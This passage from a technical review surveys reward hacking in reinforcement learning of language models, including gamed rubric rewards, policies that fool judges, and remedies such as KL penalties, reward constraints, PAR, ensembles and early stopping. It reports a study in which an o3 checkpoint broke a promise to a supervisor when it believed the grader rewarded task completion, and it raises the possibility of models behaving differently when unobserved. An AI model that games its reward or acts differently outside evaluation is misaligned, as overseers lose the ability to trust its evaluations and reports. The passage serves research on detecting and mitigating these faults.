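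Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. A judge that scores every answer ten points too low lowers its whole curve by ten points without changing its shape. A judge whose errors change as the answers change could still produce the pattern, so they also examined the answers and found them increasingly alike and template-like.

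### Items missing from the checklist

A perfect verifier would still reward only what is on the list. To isolate this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with the stronger verifier and asked the panel to compare its answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

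| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists help explain the pattern. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Simpler coverage bonuses also reward inclusion more than accuracy.

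The judges' instructions probably widened the gap in favour of the original model. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. No people compared the answers, and each configuration had only one training run.

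HealthBench scores kept rising for most of this run, although the panel rated the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions lower overall. Like the reward, HealthBench is a set of rubrics, and 76% of its weight is on things an answer should contain, so it misses many of the same flaws.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer resources but has the same limit. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow rubrics without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, so it is a useful signal for when to stop. But with the stronger verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, even though the judges preferred the original answers to the final ones.

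### When the evaluator can be fooled too

A policy can also learn to fool a judge that it never trained on. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that used reasoning models as the training judges. The trained policy's outputs also fooled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

Researchers can get around this by planting a known bias in a judge and measuring directly how much a policy exploits it, much as the exact Sudoku check exposed the errors of trained classifiers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed for this. In planted-bias experiments covered by *Checking the Checkers*, policies began exploiting six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

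The policies in most of these experiments could game their rewards without any concept of a grader. Newer models can hold beliefs about what graders reward, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to act on those beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders wanted honesty. In others, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9%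 if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. A model like the late version might behave well under any evaluator that it takes for a grader, and differently when it believes nobody is grading. The evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run, and the size of the effect varied between tasks.

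## Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have tried to limit gaming by keeping the policy close to its starting model, combining rewards differently, improving the scorer and stopping training early. These remedies address different flaws, and most need an independent measure of quality to set them up.

### Staying close to the starting model

A warm-started model rarely ends a caption with "with a" or translates everything as a hotel review, so a policy that stays close to it rarely will either. One way to keep it close is likelihood mixing, which continues training the policy on reference texts alongside the reward. This restored the readability of ROUGE-trained news summaries and prevented translations from collapsing into hotel reviews. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason. It seeks the policy that performs best when an adversary picks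 the reward model, and shows that the supervised loss helps protect against such a choice. Likelihood mixing takes little extra work if references exist, but it also pulls the policy towards any faults in them.

The KL penalty needs no references during reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

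The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the penalty "tilts" the starting model toward high-reward responses.

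Suppose a gamed output has a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1.0, while every other output has a reward of 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the gamed output by $e^{0.5/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Final probability of the gamed output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes an occasional fault the normal output. The penalty therefore needs careful tuning, and the right value depends on how much reward the unknown trick earns.

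How often the gamed output appears after training also depends on its starting probability. If it starts at one in a million, it reaches only 2.2% at $\beta = 0.05$, which is a reason to remove gamed examples from the warm-start data. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies gaming in models that write code, this filtering kept gaming near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

The formula uses only the reward and the starting probability, so it treats a rare excellent answer exactly like an equally rare trick with the same reward. A penalty strong enough to hold the trick at 1.2% also holds the excellent answer at 1.2%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Helping or Herding?*. Designers want the policy to move away from the starting model when they can be confident that doing so is an improvement.

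At the optimum, outputs with equal rewards also keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so if a checker accepts both honest solutions and hacks, their ratio doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which training was already lowering the ratio of hacks to honest solutions. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

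Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty improves the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model. At a given KL divergence, a larger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its only other effect was to make the policy settle closer to the starting model. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

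A penalty can still help when training length is fixed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding, since a policy that would otherwise have passed its peak quality does better if it stays closer to the starting model.

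### Resets and heavy tails

Since 2025, some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty to let the policy change freely, while others have kept it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that dropping it could easily make training collapse, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that small can steady training but does little to restrain a policy that has learned to game the reward.

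*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces its reference, the starting model, with a recent copy of the policy. This lets long runs keep improving, but it weakens the protection because any gaming the policy has already learned becomes part of the new reference. In the example above, training to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the gamed output to 13%. Resetting the reference and training to the new optimum raises it to 96%, the same as halving $\beta$ without a reset.

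An alternative is gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients and so favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared it with a KL penalty and with resets on Qwen2.5 models. Gradient regularisation clearly outperformed both with weaker reward models, but resets did slightly better with the strongest one. On school mathematics problems, gradient regularisation also stopped a small model from optimising a formatting reward at the expense of correct answers.

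A KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the share of outputs whose scores are too high by at least $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors of a million or more then occur once in $10^{12}$ outputs. A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability to those outputs raises its average reward by about 1,000, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its outputs are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such heavy-tailed errors allow arbitrarily high reward without any gain in quality. If large errors are rare enough, a higher reward requires a correspondingly larger KL divergence. The reward models they tested appeared to have errors of this second kind.

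BLEU, ROUGE and the usual coverage score lie between 0 and 1, so they can't produce errors of a million. They can still fail in the way shown by the example with rewards of 0.5 and 1.0.

### Turning rewards into limits

Designers can also change the reward itself to correct particular faults, as they did with the adaptive recall and F1 reward for keyphrases and the combined reward for translation. But an added term can create a new loophole. In the visual-spatial study, some answers had empty reasoning sections, so the researchers added a reward for length. The model responded by adding more empty sections.

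Another weakness of weighted sums is that a high score on one term can make up for failure on another. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by taking the minimum of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity, so a response scores 1 only if it passes all three. This gives the model less feedback, because a response that fails one test gets the same score as one that fails all three.

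In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead set a target for each reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, the word-overlap score that favours recall. The other was 1 if a classifier found that the line and the reference had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

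They first trained the model on the METEOR and intent rewards separately and used a third score to measure quality. As each reward increased, quality rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are related, they fitted a surface to the results to find the best combination. The main experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their targets. If $v_i$ is the policy's average on reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the target, training solves

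$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi}\; -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i).$$

The weights $\xi_i$ change during training. When METEOR is below 0.23, its weight rises, so overlap earns more reward. When METEOR is above 0.23, its weight falls and can become negative, at which point further overlap reduces the reward. Another version, which treats the targets as minimums and never uses negative weights, did almost as well but went past the target for intent. A version that maximised both rewards below a ceiling was less stable and did worse.

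Averaged over five runs, both successful versions beat PPO with fixed weights. Their advantage depended on accurate targets. Targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation again. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the models for three times as long, the constrained model was more stable than the one with fixed weights.

Finding the targets took ten runs of eight to ten hours each on one graphics processor, as many runs as tuning the fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets during a single run of about 20 hours. The search worked well but sometimes settled on a combination that was not the best. There were also few workable combinations, so the search may have started near a good one.

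The measure of quality is the weakest part of the study by Moskovitz and colleagues. They averaged BLEU and ROUGE-2 scores with measures of diversity and length, and chose this combination because it would eventually fall as either reward rose. The experiments show that constraints can hold a policy near a known peak in this measure, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversations.

In theory, the average of the policies seen during training is also guaranteed to approach the solution, but the final policy is not. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an algorithm to extend the guarantee to the final policy. Even with a better algorithm, someone would still have to measure where quality starts to fall.

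### Rewards that level off

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes a simpler limit called Preference as Reward, or PAR. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through an S-shaped function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

One remedy uses as the reward the reward model's estimated probability that the new answer is better than a reference answer from the starting model. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores five points higher gets 0.993. Another five points add less than 0.007. The policy therefore gains little from pushing an already high score into the range where reward models are least reliable.

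Although PAR is called reward shaping, it changes the relative value of outputs, unlike potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel out. With one reference answer, PAR keeps the outputs' order, so a gamed output that scored above every honest one still does, but by a smaller margin.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers after training with the starting model's answers, with a correction for length. The maximum MT-Bench score is 10.

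| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward-model score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Five reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

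Clipping probably failed because its ceiling follows the running mean. As the policy's scores rise, the ceiling rises with them.

The table exaggerates PAR's advantage because it compares final models, and training on the raw score produced better models earlier in the run than at the end. The paper acknowledges that PAR has a limited effect on the best model from any point in training. PAR mainly keeps quality high for longer. It adds little overhead, since one reference answer per prompt was enough.

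PAR's benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually without PAR and showed no obvious collapse. PAR helped less under GRPO, which the paper attributes to GRPO having no critic that extreme rewards could destabilise. GRPO also scales rewards within each group, which can enlarge the small differences that PAR leaves between high scores.

Two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of answers from PAR runs. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's result for PAR, but the two authors did not rate the competing methods.

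PAR puts a ceiling on the reward to deal with extreme scores from a learned scorer. A ceiling would do little against gaming of BLEU, which is already bounded, or against the "with a" trick, which raised each caption's CIDEr score only modestly.

### Penalties added during training

Designers can penalise a trick directly if they can recognise it. *Countdown-Code* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a check detects gaming. On two sets of programming problems not used in training, larger penalties cut the rate of gaming from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Performance on the real task continued to improve. The check requires some access to the true reward.

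*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties as new habits appear. In creative writing, it penalised "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" from step 10. In counselling, from step 5, it penalised answers that prematurely credit clients with insights. An evolving list of penalties can catch unforeseen habits that a fixed list would miss, but only if the judge identifies them as faults.

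### Several scorers instead of one

A trick that fools one scorer may not fool another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \text{Var}(R_i)$$

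Suppose all five score an honest answer at 1.5, while four score a gamed answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The gamed answer has the higher mean (2 against 1.5), but the honest answer has the higher minimum (1.5 against 1). The honest answer also scores higher under the uncertainty formula with $\lambda = 0.5$ (1.5 against 0), because the gamed answer's scores have a variance of 4.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with a gold scorer of 7 billion parameters. In a second version, they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label errors and 75% with them. The lowest-score and uncertainty methods showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when some labels were reversed.

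In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With the ensemble, the policy could therefore move further from its starting point without losing quality.

Five scorers take more compute to train and run than one, though the gain from adding scorers mostly levelled off at four or five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring heads achieved gold scores similar to those from three separate networks. Merging the parameters of several reward models, as in the PAR comparison, also leaves only one model to run.

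An ensemble of scorers can't correct errors that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on human preference data by comparing ensembles whose scorers differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose scorers also differed in pretraining. The second kind was more robust, but pretraining several scorers takes much more compute. Even with these ensembles, summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and chat models overused formulaic answer formats.

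Coste and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to reveal errors shared by all the scorers. The same gold scorer defined quality and supplied the training labels, and the label errors they added were random. Real errors often come from gaps in the data. For example, five scorers trained on translations in which ellipses were nearly always correct would probably all reward misplaced ellipses.

### Updating the scorer

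Fresh human labels can fill such gaps, because people judge the texts that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain in the gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d) + b\,d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single round peaks at $d = 2.7$ with a gain of 1.36. Two rounds over the same total distance would give a gain of 2.30. This calculation assumes that distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

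The main drawback is the labelling, because each round's new reward model could require thousands of judgements. RIVAL avoided this by ranking translations automatically, but its subtitle ratings fell in the third round.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the scorer at every step without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the scorer the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer. These carry some information about quality, since answers with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than answers with different labels.

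At each step, R2M trains the scorer to rate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt above the lowest-scoring one. A second training term spreads out the scores within each prompt's group of answers. R2M updates only the final scoring layer and the part that takes in the hidden states, so the updates add little time or memory.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the average score of the other samples as its baseline. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers:

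| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% |
| RLOO with a fixed scorer | 28.4% |
| Updating the scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without scorer updates | 24.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The result with noise shows that the hidden states contributed useful information. On test data from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 provided the preference labels, the scorer's accuracy also rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6% after training. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

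The scorer learns from its own rankings, so if it already gives a gamed answer the highest score in a group, the update strengthens that preference. Testing its accuracy on ordinary preference data wouldn't reveal this problem, for the same reason that the Sudoku classifiers passed their tests. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting model. Judging by the win rates, this seems to have helped in these runs, but human ratings at several stages of a longer run would be a stronger test.

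### Stopping early

Early stopping means using the checkpoint from the training step where quality peaks. It requires no change to the reward, but the designer must be able to measure when that peak occurs. In the medical rubric experiment with the weaker verifier, training would have stopped at about step 200 instead of step 450.

Human evaluation makes this expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one version to another 55% of the time, researchers need about 780 comparisons. Checking ten versions would take nearly 8,000. Developers therefore look for cheaper signals:

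- With PAR, the training reward levels off while quality is still high, so the reward curve can indicate when to stop.
- *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to discard information irrelevant to human preferences, and derives a warning indicator from its internal representation of the answers.
- The rubric researchers' check on answers with and without the rubric needs no outside judge, but it missed faults that the rubric itself left out.

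The signal used to decide when to stop training must not share the reward's faults. Google's translation team stopped when BLEU on the development set levelled off, which could not show whether BLEU had already stopped tracking translation quality. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that with several rewards, one stopping point may not suit them all, because each can stop being useful at a different time.

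Early stopping also can't improve on the best model that training produces. When Pang and colleagues rewarded translations with their error-detecting scorer, development BLEU stayed below its starting value throughout training, so early stopping based on BLEU would have kept the model from before reinforcement learning.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Flaw addressed | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
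| Likelihood mixing and warm start | Broken or unrelated text | Readable summaries with mixing; no collapse under BLEURT | Needs good reference texts |
| KL penalty | Movement into text the scorer judges badly | Less over-optimisation in runs of fixed length | No better quality at a given distance for Gao and colleagues; also blocks rare good answers |
| Constraints on each reward | Rewards that help only up to a point | Better automatic scores than fixed weights for Moskovitz and colleagues | Someone must measure the turning points; no human ratings |
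| Bounded reward (PAR) | Extreme scores from a reward model | 70.8% win rate, against 0.1% with raw scores | Little gain over the best early version; little use for BLEU |
| Penalties for known tricks | Faults that a check can recognise | Gaming fell from 38% to 15% on one test in *Countdown-Code* | Misses tricks that the check can't detect |
| Ensembles | Errors particular to one scorer | 30–75% higher gold scores for Coste and colleagues | Shared errors remain, as Eisenstein and colleagues found |
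| Fresh human labels | Text unlike the scorer's training data | Predicted gain from a fitted curve | Thousands of judgements per round |
| Scorer that adapts to the policy (R2M) | Outdated scorer | Win rate up from 28.4% to 34.5% for Huang and colleagues | Learns from its own rankings |
| Early stopping | Training past the peak | Quality peaked well before the end in the rubric experiments | Needs an independent evaluator; can't raise the peak |
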